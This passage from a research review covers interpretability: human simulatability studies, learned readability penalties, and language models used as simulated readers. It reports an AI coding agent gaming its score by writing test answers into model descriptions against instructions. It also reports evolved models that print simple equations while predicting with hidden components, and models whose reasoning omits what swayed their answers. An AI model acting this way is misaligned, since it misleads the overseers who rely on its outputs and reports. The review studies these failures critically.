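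The comparison also depended on the black box and the subject. In the housing study, people were significantly worse at predicting outputs with the plain random forest than with the decision tree. The best black box scored higher than the tree in each study, but neither difference was significant (p = 0.10 for education and 0.09 for housing). The studies show that users don't necessarily perform better with a model labelled "interpretable", but they don't show that black boxes are equally easy to understand. They also don't show which model leads to better decisions, because participants didn't have to decide which students should get tutoring or which houses an assessor should inspect.

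*Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning* (Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues, 2022) reports opposite results for preference and performance. The 231 participants watched short clips of a simulated car on a motorway and predicted what it would do next, four times without an explanation and four times with one. The explanation presented the car's rules as a decision tree, ordinary text, simplified and indented text, or a computer program. Every format expressed the same logic, so the experiment varied the presentation of the rules but not their complexity.

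People predicted the car's behaviour best with the tree. In a regression controlling for their backgrounds, they gave 1.1 more correct answers out of four with the tree than with ordinary text, and 1.3 more than with simplified text. Yet they rated the simplified text as significantly more useful than either the tree or the program. If Tambwekar and colleagues had only asked for opinions, they would have recommended the simplified text despite its worse results.

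That conclusion doesn't hold for people with little experience of computing, who scored better at prediction with the simplified text than with the tree or the program. One participant said the program made them doubt their original answer. People's attitudes were also more favourable if an introductory video showed the car finishing safely than if it showed a crash, although the car followed the same rules in both.

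How much people value explanations can also depend on their work. Hammann and Wouters (2025), in *Explainability Versus Accuracy of Machine Learning Models*, studied models that estimate what a new product will cost to make. They argue that when the task is more uncertain, people want to interact more with the model, so explainability becomes more important to them relative to accuracy. Their argument is about what users want and does not establish whether a smaller model would improve users' cost estimates.

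### Preferring a model and understanding it

Someone who favours small models can accept most of these findings and still defend a penalty on size. People can prefer a longer rule without understanding it, and a persuasive rule can be wrong. Fürnkranz and colleagues chose topics on which participants couldn't reliably judge whether a rule was valid, and never asked them to apply the rules. Some of the preference for longer rules came from participants misreading "and". A model trained to be persuasive could learn to add familiar conditions that make a rule more convincing without making it more accurate.

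This reply answers most of the evidence from ratings, including the students' opinions of the labour models. The motorway study supports it directly, because people rated one format as more useful but predicted better with another. The reply is less convincing for the doctors' opinions. They might have been mistaken about which model was better, but a hospital gains nothing from a simple model that its doctors refuse to use. Some of them may also have had a good reason for wanting more detail. If a rule depends on one test result, a reader cannot notice when that result doesn't fit the rest of the case, whereas supporting factors give the reader something to check it against. The extra detail would then help doctors detect errors, but these studies recorded only their opinions, not how many errors they caught.

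The reply doesn't weaken the apartment experiments at all, because they measured what people did. People could simulate the small visible model best but still failed to correct its worst prediction. That is a reason to doubt that simulatability is enough, but it doesn't favour larger models. People had more trouble simulating the visible model with eight features, and their estimates for ordinary apartments were worse when they used it.

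The researchers themselves benefited from a readable model. They designed the strange apartments after noticing from the coefficients that the model would add $350,000 to the price of a one-bedroom apartment for a third bathroom. They had time to study the model and were looking for a weakness, while the participants were pricing one apartment after another. A penalty on size may therefore help the person who checks a model before its release more than the people who use it afterwards.

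## Measuring human effort during training

Counting a model's parts can miss much of what makes it hard to use, but a training algorithm still needs a number to minimise. Researchers can get that number by testing people on candidate models during the search, or by collecting human data beforehand, fitting a formula to it, and using the formula as the penalty.

### Timing people as they follow a model

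In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage and colleagues let response times decide which of many accurate models to keep. Testing people is slow and computing is cheap, so they finish the training before anyone sees a model:

1. Train a large, varied collection of models and discard any whose accuracy falls below a threshold.
2. Show people one of the remaining models with some inputs, and time them as they work out its outputs.
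3. Turn the times into a score for that model, and estimate the scores of the models that nobody has tested.
4. Use the estimates to choose the next model to test, and go back to step 2.

The accuracy threshold serves the same purpose as λ. It was 95% for trees that classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous, and 80% for trees that predict from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Accuracy above the threshold doesn't count in a model's favour, so the search is for the model that people follow fastest.

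The score of model M on input x is

score(x, M) = cap − mean response time, or 0 if the mean response time exceeds the cap.

The average score over a sample of inputs serves as the prior p(M). Suppose the cap is 60 seconds and people take an average of 12, 20 and 70 seconds on three inputs. The scores are 48, 40 and 0, which average 29.3. The cap limits the influence of distracted participants, but an input that takes 70 seconds scores the same as one that takes ten minutes. The score ignores whether the answers were right, so a model that people misread quickly would score well. Lage and colleagues point out that a designer could replace response time with another measure, such as how well people detect the model's errors.

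A Gaussian process, a statistical method for predicting unknown values from similar known ones, estimates the response times for untested models. It gives each estimate a margin of uncertainty, which is wide for a model unlike any that people have tried. The program subtracts this margin from the estimated time and tests the model with the lowest result. For example, it would choose a tree with an estimate of 24 seconds and a margin of 9 (24 − 9 = 15) over one with an estimate of 20 and a margin of 2 (20 − 2 = 18). People would probably respond more slowly to the first tree, but they could respond much faster.

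The program treats two trees as similar if they rely on the same features to a similar degree. It can therefore treat a chain of questions and a balanced tree as similar, although people may need quite different amounts of time to follow them.

Nobody can simulate a large neural network by hand, so for networks the method fits a small tree to the network's behaviour around each input. If the network gives nearly the same answer throughout that neighbourhood, there is nothing to explain, and the input gets the maximum score. For example, if the maximum is 60 points and the 30% of inputs near a boundary between answers average 40, the network scores 0.3×40 + 0.7×60 = 54. A network can therefore score well mainly because few inputs lie near a boundary. Lage and colleagues tried this version only in simulations.

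### What the timed search found

In the simulations, Lage and colleagues treated one proxy, such as average path length, as the true measure of human effort. Proxies can disagree, so a designer who optimised a different one could rank the best model far down the list. The pattern of these errors differed greatly between an artificial data set and the real ones, so testing proxies on artificial data would be a poor way to choose between them.

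They then computed the true measure on only a few inputs, since people can't answer thousands of questions. This could rank the best model more accurately than computing the wrong proxy on 1,000 inputs, although the neural networks needed more inputs than the trees did. The result supports asking people a few questions instead of calculating the wrong quantity exactly, but the simulation made measuring with people look easier than it is. Its only error came from the choice of inputs, whereas real response times also vary from person to person. For trees, two of the four proxies (the number of nodes and the number of features used) don't depend on the inputs at all, so a small sample doesn't make them less accurate.

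In simulation, ten rounds of search guided by the Gaussian process found better models than ten random picks for all four proxies.

Lage and colleagues also ran the search with real people, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers in machine learning. They ran it once on the mushroom data, with nine participants, and once on the census data, with seven. Each run had ten rounds of eight questions about one tree, followed by two more rounds on trees that scored best on a proxy. Response times fell over the ten rounds, and accuracy stayed above 85%. The program had no access to node counts, path lengths or feature counts, but the search reached trees with the fewest nodes and the shortest paths on the mushroom data, and trees with the fewest features on the census data.

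Lage and colleagues conclude that different kinds of simplicity matter on different data sets. They may be right, but a single run on each data set is weak evidence. The difference could come from chance, from the participants, or from the trees that each run tested early on. None of the differences in response time were statistically significant. Practice could explain part of the improvement, because the same people took every quiz in order. As a check, one person took the same quiz ten times and got only about two seconds faster. This is reassuring, but it is a test of only one person.

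People used the final trees about as quickly as the trees that scored best on a proxy. Testing on people therefore didn't lead the search to a better tree than it could have found by optimising a simple count, though a designer wouldn't have known in advance which count to use. It might have taken less work to find the best tree by each of the four proxies, test those four on people, and keep the one they used fastest.

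A pilot study on Mechanical Turk went badly. Each participant saw only one model, because bringing the same people back for every round would have been hard.

| Tree | People | Mean time | Standard error | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium average path length | 33 | 31.6 s | 3.0 s | 26.9 s |
| High average path length | 24 | 30.9 s | 2.3 s | 30.3 s |

The tree with longer paths does better on the mean but worse on the median. With this much variation, reliably detecting a five-second difference would take roughly 130 people per tree. Lage and colleagues estimated that a full run would cost about $1,000 even with the pilot's sample sizes, which were too small. Having the same few people assess every model greatly reduced the variation, because a slow reader is slow on all of them.

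### A readability score for equations

Fitting a penalty in advance moves the human work to the start. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues, 2020) fits such a penalty for the equations that symbolic regression produces. Designers usually keep these equations readable by limiting their size.

In an online survey, 334 people each answered eight questions about randomly generated equations. Half of the questions tested simulatability by asking for the output at given inputs or for the matching graph. The rest asked how an equation behaves as one variable changes, for example whether it is always defined. People also rated their confidence in each answer. Virgolin and colleagues grouped the answers by four properties of the equations and dropped groups with fewer than ten answers, which left 73. The target for each group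 was the share of correct answers multiplied by the average confidence, which was rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For example, if 80% of the answers were correct and the average confidence was 0.5, the target was 0.4.

A linear model fitted to these groups gave

readability = 79.1 − 0.2a − 0.5b − 3.4c − 4.5d

where

- a is the number of parts (variables, constants and operations);
- b is the number of operations;
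- c is the number of operations other than addition, subtraction, multiplication and division;
- d is the number of times one of those harder operations directly follows another, as in the sine of a cosine.

The equation x₁ + x₂ × x₃ − 4 has seven parts and three operations, so it scores 79.1 − 1.4 − 1.5 = 76.2. The equation sin(cos(x₁)) has three parts, but it scores 79.1 − 0.6 − 1.0 − 6.8 − 4.5 = 66.2 if the nesting counts once. Under a penalty on size alone, sin(cos(x₁)) would score better. According to the fitted formula, adding another variable lowers readability by 0.9 points, while wrapping one function around another lowers it by 8.6.

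When Virgolin and colleagues left out each group in turn and predicted it from the others, the formula explained about 54% of the variation (a test R² of 0.545). This is respectable for four counts and so little data, but it only shows that the formula extends to new combinations of the counts, not to new people, because the same people contributed answers to many groups.

Virgolin and colleagues then used the formula in genetic programming, which repeatedly alters and recombines a population of equations and keeps the best. This method needs no λ because it returns a range of equations, from the most accurate to the most readable. They compared it with an otherwise identical search that minimised size instead, on 13 data sets with 50 runs each. Near the accurate end of the range, equations found using the learned formula had significantly lower error on new data for nine of the 13 data sets.

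The comparison matched equations by their position in each range rather than by their readability, so the learned formula's advantage isn't always as clear as that figure suggests. On data about chemical distillation towers, the typical equation found with the learned formula was longer than its rival (nine parts against six), but it was more accurate on the training data and more readable according to the formula. On aircraft noise data, the typical equation found with the learned formula was more accurate, but it had 13 parts against five and was less readable even according to the formula that the search had optimised.

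Virgolin and colleagues suggest that part of the gain in accuracy arises because a score with four inputs lets more kinds of equation survive in the population, which helps the search for reasons unrelated to readers. The survey participants did not read the equations that the search produced. Those equations could also contain exponentials and logarithms, which the survey did not include, so the formula counts a logarithm as equally hard as a sine without evidence.

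### Learning from one user's choices

A formula fitted to 334 people describes an average reader. In *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2021) replaced it with a score learned from the choices of the person who will use the equation. During the roughly ten-minute genetic search, the user sees pairs of equations from the current population and clicks on the more interpretable one. A small neural network learns to score the preferred equation higher. Its inputs are similar to the four above, plus the number of constants and of different variables.

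The network starts by imitating the 2020 formula, so its early scores aren't random. The program scores each equation ten times, switching off a random quarter of the network's hidden units each time, and chooses questions about the equations whose scores vary most.

Sixty-one engineering students used the system on data about Boston house prices, German credit applications, or both. Virgolin and colleagues had each student's network rank about 9,000 equations and compared the rankings on a scale where 0 means the same order and random orders average 1. Any two students' rankings differed by 0.13 on average. A student's ranking differed by 0.20 from the 2020 formula's ranking and by 0.25 from a ranking by size.

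These figures give only modest support for personalising the score. Some pairs of students disagreed strongly, but a typical student agreed more with another student than with either general measure, so a single score refitted to all the students' clicks might have done nearly as well. However, the figures may overstate how much the students agreed, because every network started from the same formula and all the students were studying engineering.

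In a blind comparison at the end, the students chose between equations from their own run and similarly accurate ones from searches that used either the 2020 formula or equation size. Among more complex equations, they preferred their own to the 2020 formula's by about 15 percentage points on the housing data and 10 on the credit data. They also preferred their own to the size-based equations by 20 points on the housing data, but preferred the size-based ones by 7 points on the credit data. Among simpler equations, the search method made little difference to their preferences.

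The students clicked on the equation that looked more interpretable and never had to use one. They didn't know what the variables meant, so they could judge only the form. One of the housing equations was (x₁₂ / x₁₂)(x₁₂ + x₁₂ − x₅), which simplifies to 2x₁₂ − x₅. The system doesn't simplify equations, partly because simplifying every candidate would take too long, and none of the network's six inputs indicated that x₁₂ / x₁₂ cancels.

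A follow-up, *An Analysis of the Ingredients for Learning Interpretable Symbolic Regression Models* (Nadizar, Rovito and colleagues, 2024), gave a worse result. It replaced the hand-picked inputs with counts of every operation and variable, 24 in total for the housing data, to make the system work for other kinds of model too. In a blind test, 42 students tended to prefer the equations from the unpersonalised searches.

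The most likely reason is that users gave too few answers. They gave about 50 per run, compared with about 100 in the earlier study, and the network had more to learn from them. In tests with simulated users, 50 answers were typically too few to learn a good ranking. Asking about the most uncertain equations should reduce the number of answers needed, but it only began to beat asking random questions after 200 to 400 answers. At the rate these students answered, that would take at least 40 minutes. The students were unpaid, and someone who needed the equation for their work might be more patient.

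### Reading time for charts

*COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) applied a fitted measure to generalised additive models (GAMs), which add up a separate curve for each feature, so a reader sees one graph per feature. GAMs are often accurate, but a dozen wavy graphs are a lot to take in. A sparse linear model is simpler and can fit on one chart, with a marker for each feature's coefficient.

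COGAM mixes the two. It removes weak features, turns nearly straight curves into markers on a single chart, and smooths the remaining curves. The smoothing uses an ordinary penalty, λ times the total squared curvature. The estimate of human effort comes in afterwards, when the designer chooses among the resulting models:

load = sections of curve + α × straight-line graphs + β × markers

A new section begins wherever a curve changes direction, so a curve that rises, falls and rises again has three.

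To set α and β, Abdul and colleagues timed 305 people as they studied and memorised one of 27 sets of charts. The fitted equation was

log(time) = 0.385 × curves − 0.073 × sections + 0.071 × straight-line graphs + 0.049 × markers + other terms

The other terms include the reader's age and how well they remembered the charts. The equation explained 34% of the variation in log reading time. Curves had 3.4 sections on average, so a typical curve added about 15% to reading time, compared with 7% for a straight-line graph and 5% for a marker.

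The negative coefficient on sections fits poorly with the theory, because it means that, for a given number of curves, more changes of direction went with shorter reading times. Abdul and colleagues varied the number of curves but hardly varied the number of sections per curve, so the data can't separate the two effects reliably. They combined the two effects into a small positive weight of 0.039 per section. This supports replacing curves with straight lines, but not smoothing the curves that remain.

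One of the formula's weights is also wrong. Dividing 0.071 by 0.039 gives the published α of about 1.83. Dividing the marker's weight by 0.039 gives a β of about 1.25, but the paper uses 0.686, which is the marker's weight relative to a straight-line graph. This understates the load of the markers by nearly half and makes models that use them look easier than they should.

The main study measured people's reading directly, so it didn't depend on the weights. Abdul and colleagues chose a COGAM for Boston house prices that was about as accurate as the full GAM and had about the same estimated load as the sparse linear model. They then compared all three models on people who had passed a chart-reading test.

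| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Time spent studying the charts | Longest with the GAM, similar for the other two |
| Redrawing the charts from memory | Worst with the GAM, similar for the other two |
| Rated mental effort | No significant difference |
| Working out the effect of changing a feature, with the charts in view | Best with the GAM, then COGAM, worst with the linear model |

COGAM therefore achieved what its designers intended, but the last row shows that a penalty on reading time alone would have discarded the most useful model. The GAM took longest to read, but people applied it most accurately once they could consult it. They could read its answer off a curve, whereas the linear model required them to multiply by a coefficient, and negative coefficients confused some of them.

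*Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence about changes of direction. Fifty-seven people rated the mental effort that 144 graphs required. The number of peaks and troughs in a graph, which is almost the same as COGAM's number of sections, explained 86.4% of the variation in the ratings.

This result isn't directly comparable with COGAM's 34%. Kruschel and colleagues averaged at least a dozen ratings per graph, which removes most of the differences between people, and they picked graphs that varied widely in complexity. They also removed the axis labels and asked people to rate effort instead of timing their reading. The count seems to predict well how demanding an unlabelled graph looks to an average person, but there is less reason to trust it for a doctor reading a blood pressure curve.

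### Cost, noise and new users

The methods need very different amounts of human data, and they also differ in how often somebody has to collect it again.

| Method | Human data | When to collect it again |
|---|---|---|
| Timed search | 7 or 9 people, 96 timed answers each | For each new data set or group of users |
| Readability formula | 334 people, 8 answers each | For new operations or a different kind of reader |
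| ML-PIE | 1 user, about 50 to 100 choices | For each user and problem |
| COGAM | 305 people, one reading time each | For new kinds of chart or reader |

COGAM's 305 readers cost $2.50 each, or about $760 in total, which is less than the estimate for one run of the timed search on Mechanical Turk. The fitted weights can then score any number of models at no extra cost. A fitted penalty is therefore much cheaper for a designer who trains many models of one kind. A hospital that needs only one model might do better to spend the money on its own staff.

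Recent studies suggest that time is hard to measure outside a laboratory. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tested written explanations of charts and recorded how long people spent on each page. Adding explanations raised the median page time by 6% in the main sample of 128 people, but by 80% to 158%, depending on the chart, in another sample of 63. The researchers had decided in advance not to treat page time as a measure of mental effort, because it included the time people spent entering their ratings and people could switch to another tab.

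Even when measured accurately, how long a person spends depends on both how much effort a model requires and how carefully they work. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), people had to infer a software agent's goal from explanations of its behaviour. Those who took longer overall were somewhat more accurate (a correlation of 0.325).

Asking people to choose between two models avoids having to time them, but it measures preference, and people sometimes prefer a format that they use less well. Better interfaces might make the preferences less noisy. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) compared several ways of collecting opinions during a search and got the best results from an interface that combined ratings with rankings. It didn't study interpretability, so it's unknown whether such an interface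 would help ML-PIE.

Neither approach has shown that its results carry over to new users. Lage and colleagues tested their final trees on the same researchers who had guided the search. COGAM's weights came from a study that used the same housing data as its main study and similar online workers. Only about a fifth of those who attempted either study passed the chart-reading test, and the weights may not suit the rest, who probably need readable models more. Lage and colleagues recommend testing with the people who will use the model. That deals with the problem for a known group of users, but it doesn't help a designer who releases a model to the public.

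Users also change with experience. *Incremental XAI* (2024) criticises COGAM for optimising one explanation at a time and ignoring people's ability to build up knowledge. A nurse who uses the same chart every day will soon know its shape, so how long a new user takes to memorise it may matter little. Someone who audits a different model each week is more like the participants in these experiments.

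Long-term use is expensive to study, so some researchers simulate it with language models or explicit theories of memory. *CoAX* (2026) uses a theory of memory to model how people recall similar examples when they use an explanation. Its simulated users became less accurate as they forgot more, but the number of features they paid attention to had no consistent effect. The paper checks the model against human answers, then uses it to predict how more training or more complex explanations would affect understanding. It presents these predictions as hypotheses for future studies with people.

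## Language models as stand-ins for human readers

A language model can take the same simulatability test as a person. It reads a description of a trained model and an input, then predicts the trained model's output. Researchers call a language model in this role an LLM simulator. If its results tracked people's, a training algorithm could use those results directly, without first timing people or fitting a formula.

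The main reason to use language models in place of human readers is to save time. In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried 716 models and put about 38,000 questions about them to language models. At half a minute per question, people would have needed more than 300 hours. A language model that starts afresh with each question also doesn't get tired, or faster with practice. The test works for any model with a written description. A reader can answer the same questions about a tree and a linear equation, so the test can compare the two, which a count of leaves can't do.

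Singh and colleagues designed their score, which they call "agent interpretability", for AI agents that analyse data, not for people. But they based the questions on earlier work with human readers, including the alien experiments of Lage and colleagues.

### Scoring a model by its description

Each test has four steps:

1. Generate data from a known formula, such as 3x₀ + 2x₁ plus noise, with an irrelevant third feature x₂.
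2. Fit the model to these data and print its description.
3. Give a language model the description, and nothing else, along with a question that has a definite answer.
4. Mark the answer right or wrong, allowing for a small numerical error.

A linear model fitted to these data might print y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01. When x₀ is 2 and the other features are zero, a reader should calculate a prediction of 5.97. Finding the value of x₀ that gives a prediction of 8 is harder, because the reader has to solve the equation backwards to get 2.68. In the paper's illustration, the language model passed three tests on a similar equation but failed the backwards one, although the description contained all the information required. A decision tree makes such questions easier because its leaves list the possible predictions.

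In some of the 200 tests, the language model must give the output at a given input, identify which features matter, or determine how the output changes with one of them. In others, it must find the input that would reach a target or answer a question about the model's structure, such as whether a reader could compute the model in ten operations or fewer. A model's score is the share of tests that the language model passes. Singh and colleagues used 43 of the tests, chosen at random, to guide the search and held back the other 157 to check the results.

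A coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs on its own, carried out the search. It started with a short program that defined how a model learns, predicts and prints its description. The agent rewrote the program, measured the model's accuracy and score, recorded both, and tried another idea. It received the two numbers separately and looked for models that did well on both, so there was no λ to set.

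To measure accuracy, Singh and colleagues ranked all the models by their error on each of 65 data sets, averaged the ranks, and rescaled them so that 0 is best and 1 is worst. They compared 467 new models from nine runs with 16 existing methods. Among the existing methods, TabPFN, a pretrained neural network for tables of data, had the best rank (0.16) but a score of only 0.17. Ordinary linear regression had the best score (0.69) but was much less accurate. One of the new models, HingeEBM, seemed to combine the accuracy of TabPFN with the readability of a linear equation, with a rank of 0.19 and a score of 0.71.

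The new models also helped agents analyse data. BLADE is a benchmark of 13 data sets, each with a research question and an analysis by human experts. Singh and colleagues gave four agents a package of ten evolved models, and GPT-4o graded the agents' analyses against the experts' for correctness, completeness and clarity. The weakest agent's average score rose 73%, from 4.36 to 7.52 out of 10, and the strongest agent's rose 8%, from 8.09 to 8.73. When the same wording pointed the agents to an existing package of interpretable models instead, their scores changed by less than 4% in either direction, so the emphasis in the prompt explains little of the gain.

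These are large improvements for the weaker agents. But GPT-4o both graded the analyses and answered the test questions during the search, so the models may suit GPT-4o in particular. The grades also depend on clarity and completeness, which a tidy printed summary could improve without making the conclusions more correct. In a study of mortgage lending, for example, HingeEBM's list of coefficients made a small effect of gender visible, and all four agents scored higher on that data set.

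### Recited answers and hidden predictors

The prompt told the coding agent not to write the test answers into its models, but some of its models printed the answers to development questions as part of their descriptions. The held-out tests revealed this because these models scored much lower on them. For the remaining models, the development and held-out scores had a correlation of 0.65. This somewhat overstates how closely the two scores agree, since Singh and colleagues calculated it after excluding the models whose scores disagreed most.

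HingeEBM has a different fault, which held-out questions may not expose. It first fits a bent line for each feature, then uses an explainable boosting machine to correct the remaining errors. The printed description omits this second stage and replaces each bent line with a single slope.

Singh and colleagues give an example in which the true effect of x₂ has a slope of 1.5 above zero and 0.3 below it. HingeEBM prints

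y = 1.97x₀ + 0.52x₁ + 1.54x₂ − 0.12

under the heading "Ridge Regression", which is a kind of linear model and not what HingeEBM is. If x₂ is −2 and the other features are zero, the printed equation gives about −3.2. The true value is −0.6, and the hidden stage is there to move the prediction towards it. A reader who applied the equation perfectly would therefore be wrong about the model by more than two units.

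This raises the combined result because the full predictor determines accuracy, while the readability score depends only on the printed equation. Adding a thousand rounds of boosting improves the predictor without lengthening the equation. Some test questions could expose a large gap between the two, because the marker compares the answer with the model's actual output. But all the tests use synthetic data, much of it from simple formulas that a short equation can often nearly match. The hidden stage matters more on the 65 real data sets, where the score doesn't measure whether the printed equation matches the predictions.

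The same trick appeared in several runs. Singh and colleagues highlight ten models, and the table compares what six of them print with what they use to predict.

| Model | Printed description | Predictor | Rank | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HingeEBM | Linear equation | Bent lines plus a hidden boosting machine | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| HybridGAM | One effect per feature | The same plus a hidden random forest | 0.29 | 0.68 |
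| DualPathSparseSymbolic | Short equation | Blend of boosted trees, a random forest and a linear model | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| TeacherStudentRuleSpline | Short equation | Boosted trees | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| WinsorizedSparseOLS | Linear equation with up to eight features | The same equation, after limiting extreme inputs | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| TinyDTDepth2 | Tree with four leaves | The same tree | 0.59 | 0.71 |

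The score doesn't distinguish HingeEBM from a tree with four leaves. Of the ten models, the five with ranks below 0.4 rely on boosting or random forests, and the other five have ranks between 0.48 and 0.62. Predictors that the reader can't see therefore account for most of the apparent improvement on the trade-off between accuracy and readability. HingeGAM's smaller gain seems real. The paper lists no hidden stage for it, and it beat linear regression on both measures, with a rank of 0.49 and a score of 0.78.

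It is reasonable to describe a complicated model with a simple one, as Wu and colleagues did with their trees. They reported fidelity, so a doctor could know how often each tree disagreed with the network. HingeEBM, however, presents its equation as the model itself. A designer could remove the incentive by calculating accuracy from the printed description, or by testing the description's fidelity on the real data.

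The results also depended on which language model answered the questions. Singh and colleagues repeated the tests on 41 models with GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose scores correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.83 and 0.85. GPT-5.4 was stricter, partly because it declined to answer when the description lacked the necessary information, whereas GPT-4o sometimes guessed correctly. HingeEBM's score fell to 0.50. When GPT-5.4 answered the questions during a new search, the gains over linear regression were small. One of the best new models scored 0.73, compared with 0.69 for linear regression, with about the same accuracy.

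The correlations show that language models agree with one another, but Singh and colleagues say it is unclear how well the score measures readability for people. Some pass rates look unlike human behaviour. In the held-out tests, the language model passed 29% of the time when predicting the output for data with two to four features, and 90% of the time for data with seven to nine. There were only three tests of each kind, so the difference may be due to the particular numbers used. But people would almost certainly find the longer sums harder, as they did with the apartment model that had eight features.

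### Simulators that already know the answer

The tests in Agentic-imodels use features called x₀ and x₁, so a simulator can't answer from general knowledge. Many other studies use familiar tasks, which allow a simulator to do so. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found this problem when they replicated ConSim, a method some of them had introduced in 2025 for comparing explanations of text classifiers.

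In ConSim, a classifier might sort short biographies by occupation or film reviews into positive and negative. The simulator can see 20 texts with the classifier's answers and an explanation of how the classifier works, and then predicts its answers for 20 new texts. The explanations describe "concepts" that a program extracts from the classifier's activations, each represented by a list of words. The classifier gets half of all the texts wrong, so a simulator can't do well just by knowing the right answers.

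The replication used six data sets and four open language models, and added two kinds of explanation: lists of the words that most influenced an answer, and prose justifications. It broadly reproduced the original ranking of methods, with concepts from sparse autoencoders near the top. But the differences between methods were small, and the simulators often did well without any explanation.

On several data sets, simulators scored above 0.7 when given only the task and the names of the classes, with no explanations and none of the classifier's answers. A simulator that always gave the correct label would score 0.5, because the classifier is wrong on half of the texts. To reach 0.7, a simulator must make the same mistake as the classifier on at least 40% of the texts the classifier gets wrong. Perhaps the same texts are hard for both models. A high score therefore doesn't show that the simulator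 learned anything from an explanation.

Explanations slightly raised scores with three of the four simulators but lowered them with Llama 3.1 8B. The content of the explanations often made little difference. For a classifier that distinguished dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the concept for "dentist" with words such as "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". Another gave "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor" as evidence against being a dentist. Both methods averaged 0.712 on this task. Telling the simulator to reproduce the classifier's answers even when it disagreed with them generally lowered the scores.

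Poché and colleagues suggest that simulators mostly solve the original task themselves and adjust their answers only slightly in response to the explanations, though they don't claim to have proved that simulators ignore explanations. The gains from explanations were clearest when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger, annoyance and neutral comments. This fits their account because general knowledge helps less with such classes.

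ConSim's own remedy was to replace the class names with labels such as "Class_0", so that the simulator has to work out what each label means from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues tested this with a deliberately useless explanation, which said only that Class_0 was associated with the concept "surgeon", and it beat every real explanation. It revealed the hidden class name, so the simulator could sort the biographies itself without being told anything about how the classifier makes decisions or where it goes wrong. Removing class names from the explanations wouldn't be enough, because a synonym or a list of typical words would also give them away.

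Poché and colleagues make five recommendations:

- Use more of the texts that the classifier gets wrong, since these show what is specific to it.
- Include an explanation that only leaks the class names, and check that real explanations beat it.
- Use several simulators, report their results separately, and prefer more capable ones.
- Repeat the test on enough samples, and report the size of each effect as well as its significance.
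- Choose new or difficult tasks that a simulator can't solve from what it already knows.

The fifth is probably the most useful, but it is hard to follow when explaining a classifier for an ordinary task. The simulators in the replication had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason before answering. More capable simulators might make better use of explanations, but they would also be better at solving the task without them.

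### Training explanations to be predictive

A simulator's success can also serve as a reward. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) use it to train the reasoning that a language model writes before giving an answer. People often read this reasoning to learn why the model gave its answer, but it can leave out what influenced that answer.

Suppose a multiple-choice question begins with a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, and the model answers B. The simulator reads the question, the reasoning and the answer, then predicts what the model would have answered without the note. If the model writes in its reasoning that it preferred A but deferred to the professor, the simulator can correctly predict A. If the model invents an argument for B instead, the simulator will probably predict B and be wrong. The reward therefore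 encourages the model to mention when it defers to the professor, and not to claim that a note mattered when it didn't, but it doesn't discourage the deference itself.

A second simulator sees the question and answer but not the reasoning. When the reasoning turns a wrong prediction into a right one, or a right one into a wrong one, the example gets a high weight of 5. Leaving out a small constant, training minimises

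−R log p(good reasoning) − 0.4 R log(1 − p(bad reasoning))

where R is the weight and p is the probability that the model assigns to that piece of reasoning and its answer. This makes reasoning that led to a correct prediction more likely, and reasoning that misled the simulator less likely.

If a model never mentions the note, training has no good examples to reinforce. Hase and Potts therefore have an untrained copy of the model rewrite bad reasoning to acknowledge the note's influence. The copy makes up to ten attempts, stopping once the simulator predicts correctly. Training with these rewrites took two hours to reach a level that took more than ten hours with ordinary trial and error.

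The measure of success is the geometric mean of two rates: how often the simulator recognises that a note changed the answer, and how often it recognises that a note made no difference. On a set of logic problems, training raised the first rate from 12% to 87%, while false alarms stayed below 3%, which kept the second rate above 97%. If the second rate is 97%, the geometric mean is √(0.87 × 0.97), or about 92%. Across four data sets, training raised the geometric mean by 31 to 48 percentage points.

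Several checks support the result:

- The simulator that saw only the answers did not improve, so the gain came from the reasoning.
- Training worked with either of two simulators, and the improvement carried over to kinds of note that the model had not seen in training.
- A smaller model, trained on one set of exam questions, improved by 28 to 47 points on three other data sets.
- The accuracy of the model's answers usually changed by no more than one or two points.
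- Training worked much better than instructing the model to reason faithfully, even when the instructions described the test.

The method worked much less well when the model couldn't tell what it needed to explain. In a second version, a language model wrote related questions, for instance by changing "most" to "least", and the simulator predicted the answers to them. Accuracy rose by only about two points. On two of the four data sets, the gain came from changes in the model's answers rather than more informative reasoning, and a fifth data set showed no gain. Training also improved the results only slightly for notes that argued against an answer, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. The measure rose from 53% to 57% for these notes, but from 34% to 72% for notes in favour of an answer.

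This reward is harder to exploit than the Agentic-imodels score because it compares the model's account with its behaviour on related questions from the same data set, so a tidy but false account would lower the reward. However, it does not make the network itself simpler, and it checks only the changes the designer thought to test.

All the simulators were language models, so the experiments don't measure whether the reasoning helps people. The notes very likely would. One trained model, swayed by a user's opinion on a moral question, wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective," which takes no special skill to understand. The two-point gain on related questions is less certain to carry over to people, because it may depend on small changes of wording that a person wouldn't notice.

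### How well simulators match people

*Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) provides the most encouraging comparison. It repeated a published experiment with seven language models in place of the human participants. In the original experiment, people used explanations to predict whether an app would judge a driver to be over the alcohol limit or an unfamiliar chemical to be safe. They also rated how helpful the explanations were and how confident they felt. The analysis tested whether each of these three results depended on the topic, the type of explanation, or the combination of the two, for a total of nine statistical tests.

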